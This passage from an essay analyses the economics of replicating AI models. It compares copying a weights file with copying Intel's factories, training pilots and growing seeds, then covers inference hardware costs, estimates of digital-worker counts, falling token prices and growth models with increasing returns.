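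The disagreement is therefore about how much more time and money a successor would need if the knowledge were forgotten. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger "unmaking" that would also require dismantling institutions and supplies of material. This version seems more defensible, since a state that kept its laboratories and factories could train new designers in them. Dennis estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable designer.

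The skills in a model file don't fade from lack of practice. A company could store the file for 30 years and recover every skill in it, if someone had kept the disk readable and the company still had software and chips that could run the model.

### Copying a factory exactly

Intel, the chip maker, had a similar problem to the laser one, but within a single company. When its engineers moved a manufacturing process from the factory where they had developed it to others, the share of working chips dropped and then slowly recovered. Managers called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the graph. Intel (1998) describes the causes and the cure in the company's *Technology Journal*. Engineers at each new factory had tried to improve the process as they installed it, but it had hundreds of interacting steps, so no one could predict what a change would do. In one generation of chips, a reliability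 problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and the factories' yields took about a year to match.

The solution was a rule called "Copy Exactly!" Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. Chris McDonald, an Intel engineer, explains in the journal that a vacuum pump with fewer bends in its pipe isn't acceptable even if it gives the same pressure, because only an identical installation is sure to keep giving the same result when the equipment ages and its surroundings change. The length of a cooling hose had once had catastrophic effects.

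Intel checked each copied factory at four levels. Engineers compared the inputs to each machine, such as gas flow and temperature, then the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film, then small test structures on the silicon, and finally the finished chips. If a measurement didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than adjust something else to compensate. They also audited both factories, recorded every known difference, and made later improvements at all sites together.

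Using this method, two new factories matched the yields of the original, and Intel came to expect matching yields from the first test wafer. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers had only a short list of differences to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in the settings.

Getting engineers to comply was harder than matching pipes, because engineers build careers on improving things. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by Stanford University's centre for technology entrepreneurs, an Intel executive recalls that his staff asked whether they could vote on the policy. He told the 21 of them in the room that he had 22 votes. He adds that Intel's factories even use the same paint and tiles. McDonald's paper is less extreme and advises against spending money on matching things that have no effect.

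Copy Exactly! resembles copying a file of weights in that the copier reproduces details without knowing which of them matter. But a computer copies the file in one automatic operation, while Intel needed audits, measurements and committees to copy a factory. Intel also had to buy the second factory. Copying spared the company the year of poor yields but did not make the equipment cheaper. A chip plant of the late 1990s contained $2 billion of equipment, ran 300 to 500 processing steps and employed about 1,000 direct staff. The same issue of the journal includes a warning of future plants costing $20 billion, which is roughly what a leading-edge factory costs today.

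### Training one more specialist

Employers cannot apply Intel's method to people. A flying school can give every student the same aircraft, instructors and syllabus and still produce pilots of differing ability. Each student also has to spend the time training. After a first degree, a surgeon in the United States typically spends four years at medical school and then at least five years in residency, operating under supervision.

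*How much does it cost to train an Air Force pilot?* (Hollings, 2023) reproduces RAND Corporation estimates of the cost of training one US Air Force pilot, in 2018 dollars. Training costs about $1.1 million for a pilot of the C-17 transport, $5.6 million for the F-16 fighter, and $10.9 million for the F-22. Much of the difference presumably comes from the aircraft, since hundreds of training hours in an expensive jet use up fuel, maintenance and the jet's working life. *The High Cost of the Pilot Shortage*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that an Air Force general gave a congressional subcommittee a similar total of about $11 million to prepare a pilot of the newest fighters for a first operational squadron.

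A pilot who reaches that first squadron still needs years to become an experienced combat pilot, and the Mitchell Institute's *Want Combat Airpower?* (2025) casts doubt on whether the Air Force could replace its losses fast enough in a major war. In 2024 the Air Force was short of nearly 1,850 pilots, including 1,142 fighter pilots. By RAND's figures, training pilots to fill the fighter vacancies alone would cost between $6 billion and $12 billion. The general told the subcommittee that recruitment was not the problem. Pilots were leaving in mid-career, when airlines were eager to hire them, and the Air Force lost their skills when they left.

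Wright's law offers little relief here, because the thousandth pilot has to practise landing for about as long as the first did.

### Physical things that copy cheaply

Some physical things are much closer to software in how easily they can be copied. Printed books are cheap to reproduce once the type is set. Text is also digital, so it can be copied without passing on small flaws. A printer resetting a page with a smudged "e" can still recognise the letter and will use a clean one. Moulds make shapes cheap to copy too. A steel mould for plastic parts can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but until it wears out, it can produce each part in well under a minute from a few cents' worth of plastic.

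Seeds don't need a separate factory to reproduce. A grain of wheat contains both the instructions for a wheat plant and the living machinery that carries them out. Given soil, water and sunlight, it produces several dozen new grains in a season. At 40 grains per plant, one grain becomes 1,600 after two harvests and 64,000 after three. How closely the offspring resemble the parent depends on the crop. Wheat mostly pollinates itself and breeds nearly true, while the seeds of a good apple usually grow into trees with different fruit, so growers propagate apples by grafting cuttings.

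Bacteria reproduce even faster. In ideal conditions *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, divides about every 20 minutes, so one cell can double 30 times in ten hours and become more than a billion. DNA uses a fixed set of four letters, and the cell's enzymes check each new strand, which keeps errors down to roughly one mutation per thousand divisions. These errors still accumulate, so laboratories and breweries keep frozen master cultures and start again from those, much as a factory returns to its standard gauge.

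Cheap replication is thus much older than computers, and a wheat seed has one advantage over a model file, since it grows its own hardware. But the seed can only make more wheat. A breeder who wants a new kind must spend years crossing plants and then multiply the seed season by season. None of these physical replicators combines exact copying with general-purpose hardware and a wide range of skills, as a model does.

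The table compares the next unit in four cases: the thousandth aeroplane of one type at a 20 per cent learning rate, a US fighter pilot, a grain of wheat, and the 400-gigabyte model file from the earlier examples.

| | Machine (aeroplane) | Trained person (fighter pilot) | Seed (wheat) | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Close, within tolerances | Meets a standard, but ability varies | Nearly true to type, with occasional mutations | Exact, if someone verifies the checksum |
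| Time | Weeks or months | Years | One growing season | About an hour at one gigabit per second |
| Inputs | Metal, energy, tools and skilled labour | A trainee, instructors, aircraft and fuel | Soil, water, sunlight and farm work | Disk space, a network connection and a little electricity |
| Cost of the next unit | About 11% of the first | About $5.6 million (F-16) to $10.9 million (F-22), in 2018 dollars, from Hollings | A fraction of a cent | Very little to store, but running it takes chips and power |

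## What it costs to make and run a copy

A drive big enough to store a trillion-weight model costs around $100, while the chips needed to run the model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Duplicating the file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is about this size.

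Amazon has long charged about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for standard cloud storage, so storing K2 there would cost $23 a month. Its list price for sending data to the internet is about 9 cents per gigabyte, or $90 for the whole file. That price is probably well above Amazon's own cost, since the company doesn't charge customers to move a file from storage to a server in the same region. A developer that sent out a thousand copies at list price would pay $90,000. That is very little compared with a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, so the claim of negligible cost is fair for the file alone.

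### Why the weights must sit in fast memory

Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, explains that a chip must fetch all of a model's active weights from memory for each new token. K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for any one token. It has about 32 billion active weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes at one byte each.

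A fast solid-state drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second. If K2 ran from the drive, each token would take about three seconds and a 500-word answer more than half an hour. The operator can't leave the inactive experts on the drive either, because the next token may need them.

Chip designers get around this by placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. The table lists the memory sizes and speeds that SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives for three Nvidia GPUs, and adds the number of each needed to hold a terabyte of weights.

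| GPU | Memory | Speed of memory | GPUs needed to hold 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | 8 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB per second | 6 |

Operators usually rent or buy these GPUs in servers of eight, and they need spare memory for each conversation's temporary data. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a server costs hundreds of thousands.

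### One set of weights, many users

Loading a model weight from memory takes much longer than computing with it, so when a chip generates text for only a few users, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. By Wing's figures, the chip then does one or two operations for each byte it loads, although it was designed to do two or three hundred.

An operator can keep a chip's arithmetic units busy by batching many users' requests together. The chip fetches a block of weights, uses it for one token in every conversation in the batch, and then fetches the next block. If each user needs two operations per byte of weights, a batch of 100 to 150 users would be enough. A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts.

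Suppose a server with eight B200s rents for $32 an hour and runs a model that uses all of its trillion one-byte weights for every token. Together, the eight GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second, so they can read all the weights 64 times a second and generate at most 64 tokens a second for a single user. That is about 230,000 tokens an hour, or $139 per million. If the server generates tokens for 100 users at once, each at the same speed, the cost falls to $1.39 per million.

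Real servers don't do quite so well, because users can share the weights but not their caches, the stored results of earlier calculations on each conversation. A long document produces a large cache, which takes up memory and has to be read again for every token. Cost also trades off against speed. According to Tom's Hardware, a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many clients at once, but a bigger batch usually makes each client wait longer.

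Batching lets one running copy of a model handle many conversations at the same time. In Erdil and Besiroglu's rough figures, a copy occupies a few dozen GPUs and can handle a hundred or more conversations at once. An operator who wants one more translator may therefore need only a free place in a batch, rather than another copy of the weights in memory.

### What a finished task costs

Most of the cost of a token comes from buying the equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and its operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year. Spread over ten years, the up-front cost would be $3.8 billion a year, about four times the operating expenses, and servers become obsolete much sooner than that. An idle GPU therefore costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one.

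The customer's bill also depends on the number and type of tokens a task uses. An AI agent fixing a bug in a program may read files, edit them and run tests over dozens of turns, and the model receives the whole record of the work so far at each turn. Providers charge less for the part of the record that the model has already processed and cached. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the resulting costs for coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, K2's successor.

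| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low thinking effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of cost, low thinking effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Share of tokens, maximum thinking effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of cost, maximum thinking effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that an output token cost five times as much as a new input token and 50 times as much as a cached one. A buyer therefore can't estimate the price of a task well from the price per token without also knowing how many tokens the model will generate while reasoning and how often it will process its earlier output again.

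### Counting digital workers

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the training compute would run about 300 million copies for a year. No developer is known to have trained a model with close to 10³⁰ FLOP, so this was a projection about a future system.

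In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried the same kind of calculation on an existing company, OpenAI, and its model at the time, GPT-5. They estimated how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day and divided that by the number that would match one person's working day.

They estimated the daily tokens in two ways, from hardware and from usage. For the hardware estimate, they estimated that OpenAI had inference capacity equal to 480,000 H100s, which could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day after allowing for idle arithmetic units. GPT-5 probably takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so this capacity would produce very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for other companies'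 software that calls OpenAI's models makes 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The first method of converting tokens into working days uses the speed of human thought, estimated at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours, that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

This conversion treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token's worth of human thought, which it may not be. The other conversion uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day's work. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would do a day's work for 2.4 to 24 million people.

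Denain and colleagues combined their estimates into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a 750-fold range. The median is close to 7.6 million, the middle of the task-based range on a logarithmic scale, so the figure based on thinking speed seems to have had little influence on it. That seems right, since the task-based conversion at least counts finished work.

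Even so, the answer depends heavily on the task. A professional translator might produce 2,500 words a day, which GPT-5 could write in about 3,300 tokens if it translated directly. By that measure, 19 trillion tokens would match more than 5 billion translators, far more than anyone could use. For a job GPT-5 couldn't do, the number would be zero. Denain and colleagues say that the 7 million figure applies only to tasks the models could already perform. Most of the tokens were also already in use, so OpenAI could not have assigned them all to new work without turning away existing customers.

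The article compares its result with an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a brain would use 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so 10²⁵ FLOP would support about 100,000 brains. The article describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is 70. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, and the article's summary refers to "tens of millions" of workers, so the ratio and that phrase may both be left over from an earlier draft.

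The comparison also assumes 24 hours of computing a day for each brain, while the other methods count an eight-hour day. If the brain is counted for eight hours too, the same computing power would support about 350,000 workers, and the ratio would fall to 20. The remaining difference is well within the uncertainty of both methods, particularly since nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to match a brain.

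### The count with newer figures

OpenAI's capacity has grown since that estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for inference. If we replace the 480,000 in the calculation with about 870,000 and keep everything else the same, the 7 million workers become about 13 million.

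Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If each developer used half its capacity for inference, and its models needed as much computing per task as GPT-5 did, together they could have run about 45 million digital workers. That is more than the workforce of most countries, but little more than 1 per cent of the world's.

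Counting FLOP probably understates how fast this capacity is growing, because memory and the links between chips also limit inference. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a separate estimate from October 2026, based on memory supply. It found that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. These figures are not equivalent to numbers of workers, because an agent running day and night may do more or less work than one person.

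Speed also complicates the count. In *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people, but a job whose steps must be done in order would finish much sooner with one fast copy than with 50 slow ones. The forecast assumes that AI will by then have greatly sped up AI research, so it is weaker evidence about running costs than a count of existing chips.

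### Falling prices and rising bills

Even if running a copy is expensive now, the cost might soon fall to almost nothing. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on one of six standard tests. Each year, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900, depending on the score, and by a factor of 40 for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines were recent and may not last.

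Cheaper tokens don't save money if a model needs many more of them, and reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running an entire benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price at the time. It includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimates that the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

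They then looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company can offer them. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and model design. Some of the overall price drop therefore reflects cheaper chips and stronger competition among sellers.

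A later Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of about 13 a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure by looking at the whole market instead of only its cheapest models. He combined 21,024 posted prices with estimates of each model's ability from its benchmark scores to measure how the price of a token changed for a given ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. The posted prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about as much, and half of the improvement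 came in two months. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | Three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman, in Epoch AI | Tasks at a given level of performance | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
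| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

These results can be partly reconciled. A buyer who wants only what the best model of 2024 could do can switch to a small new model for a fraction of the old price. A factor of 5 or 13 applies to this buyer, while Zhu's applies to the average model on sale. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, so the period chosen and the level of ability must matter too. Zhu couldn't establish that the price of a completed task fell at all. That isn't strong evidence against Emberson and Roodman, because his token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier.

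Buyers who always want the best model have instead faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On one test of graduate-level science, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

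The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this burden will persist. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, reinforcement learning makes models better at hard tasks largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, which make each use more expensive. Epoch AI accepts much of this, including that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since the first reasoning models.

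Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions whether the rising bills matter, because models now attempt longer tasks, for which people also charge more. For tasks of the length that a frontier model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3 per cent of what a person would, and this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Consistent with this, Denain and colleagues put the cost of an hour-long programming task at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 for an engineer.

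The 3 per cent figure does not include failed attempts. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, which raises the cost to 6 per cent if somebody can spot the failures for free. If an engineer spends a tenth of the original task's time checking each attempt, the total is about 26 per cent, most of it the engineer's pay. Computing costs are small compared with wages for many tasks that models can do, but unlike the cost of the file, they are not negligible.

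### Chips, memory and power

An operator may also be unable to buy as much computing as it wants, even if the price per task is low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the supply of AI computing was tight in 2026 and that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent by May. These higher prices may partly explain why Zhu found no fall in token prices in those months. However, he attributes earlier falls to the arrival of particular models, so the pause could simply mean that few such models arrived.

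Memory is one of the bottlenecks. Making HBM requires stacking and precisely connecting several memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities. In Dean's April 2025 forecast, HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor are the main limits on AI chip production through 2027. AI companies also compete with other buyers for memory. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers. Production has still grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, reaching 70 million terabytes per second in early 2026, which is equivalent to about 21 million H100s.

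Power is also scarce, but it adds little to the price of a token. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Scaling Denain and colleagues' figure up to the newer chip count gives 34 trillion tokens a day. If half of the capacity went to inference and produced that many tokens, a million tokens took about 0.7 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is about 5 cents of electricity, while GPT-5's price was $10 per million output tokens.

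The difficulty is getting enough power to one place in time, because grid connections and new power stations often take years. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, as reported by The Decoder, that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Dean forecasts about 60 gigawatts for AI worldwide by the end of that year, including 50 in the United States, where they would use about 3.5 per cent of generating capacity.

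The leading developers have so far grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20 per cent and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry could build new capacity. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

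## Increasing returns from training once and running many copies

AI companies can't keep quadrupling their computing capacity unless the economy grows fast enough to pay for it. Some researchers think copying AI skills could make the economy grow that fast, because an economy run by AI would more than double its output if it had twice as many chips. Their argument extends Romer's argument about ideas in general.

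### Romer's argument about ideas

Let Y be a firm's output, A the ideas it uses, and X its rival inputs, such as factories, workers and materials:

Y = F(A, X)

A firm that doubles X and keeps A the same doubles its output, as Romer's disk-drive company could by building a second factory for the same design. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If A also improves, output more than doubles, and the firm has increasing returns. Suppose twice the design work would have let each drive store 50% more. Doubling the design work, factory and staff together would then triple the total storage the company made each year.

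Under increasing returns, price competition can stop firms from recovering the cost of design. If rivals pushed the price of a drive down to its marginal cost, sales would pay for the factory and the workers but leave nothing for the designers. Romer concluded that an economy that depends on ideas needs firms with some monopoly power, and will still employ too few skilled people in research.

Increasing returns also don't guarantee that growth speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries as different as farming and semiconductors that ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. An economy of AI workers could expand that effort by buying more chips, whereas a country that gets richer still needs people to raise and educate more researchers.

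### Four times the output from twice the compute

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Besiroglu model an AI system's output as a function f(T, I), where T is the compute used to train the model and I is the compute used to run it.

One assumption is that output is proportional to inference compute, I. Twice as many copies of the same model do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute from a model trained with compute T.

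The other is that a developer can trade training against inference without changing the output. Training a small model for longer than usual, for example, can make it as good as a larger one that costs more to run. In the other direction, an operator can make up for a weaker model by having it produce several answers and picking the best. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of x can keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c:

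f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

The number c measures how valuable training is. If c is 1, a model trained with ten times the compute needs a tenth of the inference to do the same work. If c is 2, it needs a hundredth. Since the equation holds for any x, we can set x equal to T:

f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c) = g(1) × I × T^c

Because g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c. Doubling both training and inference compute therefore multiplies output by 2^(1 + c), which is four when c is 1. The essay illustrates this with four systems, the smallest of which uses 10²⁶ FLOP each for training and inference.

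| System | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Output compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |

System B produces twice as much as A by running twice as many copies. System C uses the same inference compute as A, but its model is better trained and produces twice as much. System D runs C's model with twice the inference compute, so it produces four times as much as A with twice the total compute.

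This is why Erdil and Besiroglu say that AI gains from replication as well as innovation. Doubling both people and equipment doubles output with existing methods, and doubling the number of researchers also improves the methods. AI systems that could do research would bring the same benefit. But a developer can also improve every AI worker at once with a single better training run, which has no equivalent for people. Copying alone gives only constant returns, as in System B, so "replication" is a slightly misleading name for this advantage. The extra output comes from spending more on a skill that every copy then shares.

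### Chips that make more chips

The essay goes on to imagine an economy in which AIs manufacture computer chips, and chips are the only kind of equipment. K is the stock of chips, a fraction q of which does training while the rest does inference. Chips never wear out, and the economy puts all its output into making more of them. Leaving out constants, the equations are:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

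dT/dt = q × K

The first equation gives the number of new chips per unit of time, and the second gives the compute added to training. Dividing the first by K shows that the stock of chips grows at a rate of (1 − q) × T^c. If training stopped, this rate would stay constant, and the stock would grow like savings at a fixed interest rate. But some of the new chips go into training, which makes the AIs better at making chips, so the growth rate keeps rising.

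Erdil and Besiroglu plot the case where c is 1, half the chips do training, and K and T both start at 1. In the exact solution, the stock of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time, and the next four doublings take 0.65, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.21 units. The stock becomes infinite after about 3.14 units. That is physically impossible, so something the model omits, such as silicon or electricity, would have to run short first. The unit of time is arbitrary, so the model doesn't predict a date.

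The essay's informal explanation is that T doubles whenever K does. In the exact solution, T eventually doubles only each time K quadruples, so growth accelerates more slowly, but still without limit.

Wear and tear wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses about 30 per cent of its value a year through breakdown and obsolescence. A constant rate of loss lowers the growth rate by the same amount every year, while training keeps raising it. The assumption that chips are the only equipment matters more, because a chip factory also needs buildings, lithography machines and purified chemicals, and copying a model produces none of these.

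### How far training can replace inference

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. *GATE* uses a range of 1 to 2 for the same trade-off. Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and their figures convert to roughly 1 to 2 in Erdil and Besiroglu's terms. All three estimates rest on earlier work at Epoch AI, so they are not independent. The last two rely on a 2023 report that predates today's reasoning models.

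Any value of c above zero gives increasing returns, so the uncertainty about c affects how large they are. Doubling all the compute multiplies output by 2.8 if c is 0.5, by 4 if it is 1, and by 8 if it is 2.

The trade-off also has a limited range. According to *GATE*, most techniques can shift compute between training and inference by a factor of 10 to 100, and combining them rarely extends the range beyond a few factors of ten. If a task is far too complex for a model, running the model longer won't help, and the developer has to train a bigger one.

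This limit weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a developer who expands training and inference compute together never has to trade much of one for the other. Suppose c is 1 and the trade-off works only while training compute is between one tenth of inference compute and ten times as much. A developer who starts with one unit of each and doubles both gets the same output as a system with one unit of training and four of inference. That system is within the permitted range, so its output is four times the original. The developer can repeat this step at any scale.

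But the returns can't increase forever. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that every product takes some minimum amount of computing, and a model can't write an original token with less than about one FLOP. This limit alone leaves a lot of room, since even if c were 1, it would take 37 to 39 doublings of training compute to bring GPT-5's 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token down to one. The more practical limit is that training eventually stops making a model better at a given task. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore claim increasing returns only for some number of doublings, which varies by product.

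### Work that more copies cannot speed up

Erdil and Besiroglu list among their unrealistic assumptions that output grows in proportion to the number of copies. The assumption works well for separate jobs, since ten copies that each translate 100 contracts a day can translate 1,000, provided there are that many to translate. It works badly for a single project whose steps depend on one another. If a fifth of the work has to be done in order, even unlimited copies can finish the project at most five times as fast as one copy.

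Research matters most for growth, and many of its steps are hard to do in parallel. The economist Phil Trammell, in work cited by *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), argues that limits on parallel work could delay explosive growth even after AI has automated research and development.

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A company that adds a million AI researchers without adding chips for experiments may get many more proposals but be able to test hardly more of them than before. Nobody knows how serious this constraint is, because attempts to measure how far researchers can substitute for experimental compute have been inconclusive.

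The research may also get harder as it goes on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, a second robot clears them sooner but gets no more fruit. Similarly, if the agent can make only the easier improvements, running more copies speeds up the work without changing how much the model can eventually discover.

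Even when output doubles, its value may not double. The essay's basic argument assumes constant prices, but the essay acknowledges that rising AI output could lower them. If a company sells four times as many translations at a quarter of the price, it has no more money for chips than before. A company may also have to pay more per chip if it suddenly wants twice as many.

### Adding frictions to the model

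*GATE* keeps the main idea of the chip economy but adds many of the missing constraints. It treats training as a fixed cost that produces non-rival weights, and inference as a recurring cost. Extra training mainly widens the range of tasks AI can do, while extra inference mainly adds "digital workers" to tasks it can already do, though it can also make a few harder tasks possible. For example, if each tenfold increase in training is worth a hundredfold increase in inference, and the largest training run used 10³⁰ FLOP, running that model with 100 times the usual inference would make it as capable as one trained with 10³¹ FLOP.

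The share of tasks that AI can do depends on two numbers that the user chooses: the training compute needed to automate everything, and how far below that level AI starts to automate tasks beyond those it already does. If the gap is five factors of ten, each tenfold increase in compute automates another fifth of the work AI couldn't already do. A narrower gap makes automation more sudden. Neither number has been measured, and together they largely determine when the simulated economy takes off.

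*GATE* also makes rapid expansion expensive. A chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and the model's cost of adding computing capacity rises faster than the square of the rate of investment. It caps the world's usable compute at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is what chips of the highest theoretical efficiency could do with 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That cap is so far above current capacity that costs and construction times would limit expansion much sooner.

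In the basic version of *GATE*, an all-knowing planner chooses every investment for the benefit of consumers. Real investors don't know how well the next model will work and can't collect all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems. It omits shortages of training data and assumes a fixed list of tasks. It is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for forecasting growth.

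### The weak-links objection

Many economists doubt that growth would accelerate dramatically, mainly because they expect people will still have to do some of the work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a computer can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth can't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest.

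Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how strong the effect is. They divide production into tasks and use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output from some tasks can't make up for a shortage of the rest. For instance, free and instant translation in a hospital doesn't reduce the need for nurses.

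Suppose AI does a group of tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would add only about 2 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti also consider half of all human labour, which is about a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, making that labour infinitely productive would raise GDP by 19 per cent (their preliminary draft gives 18). The table applies the formula to other values.

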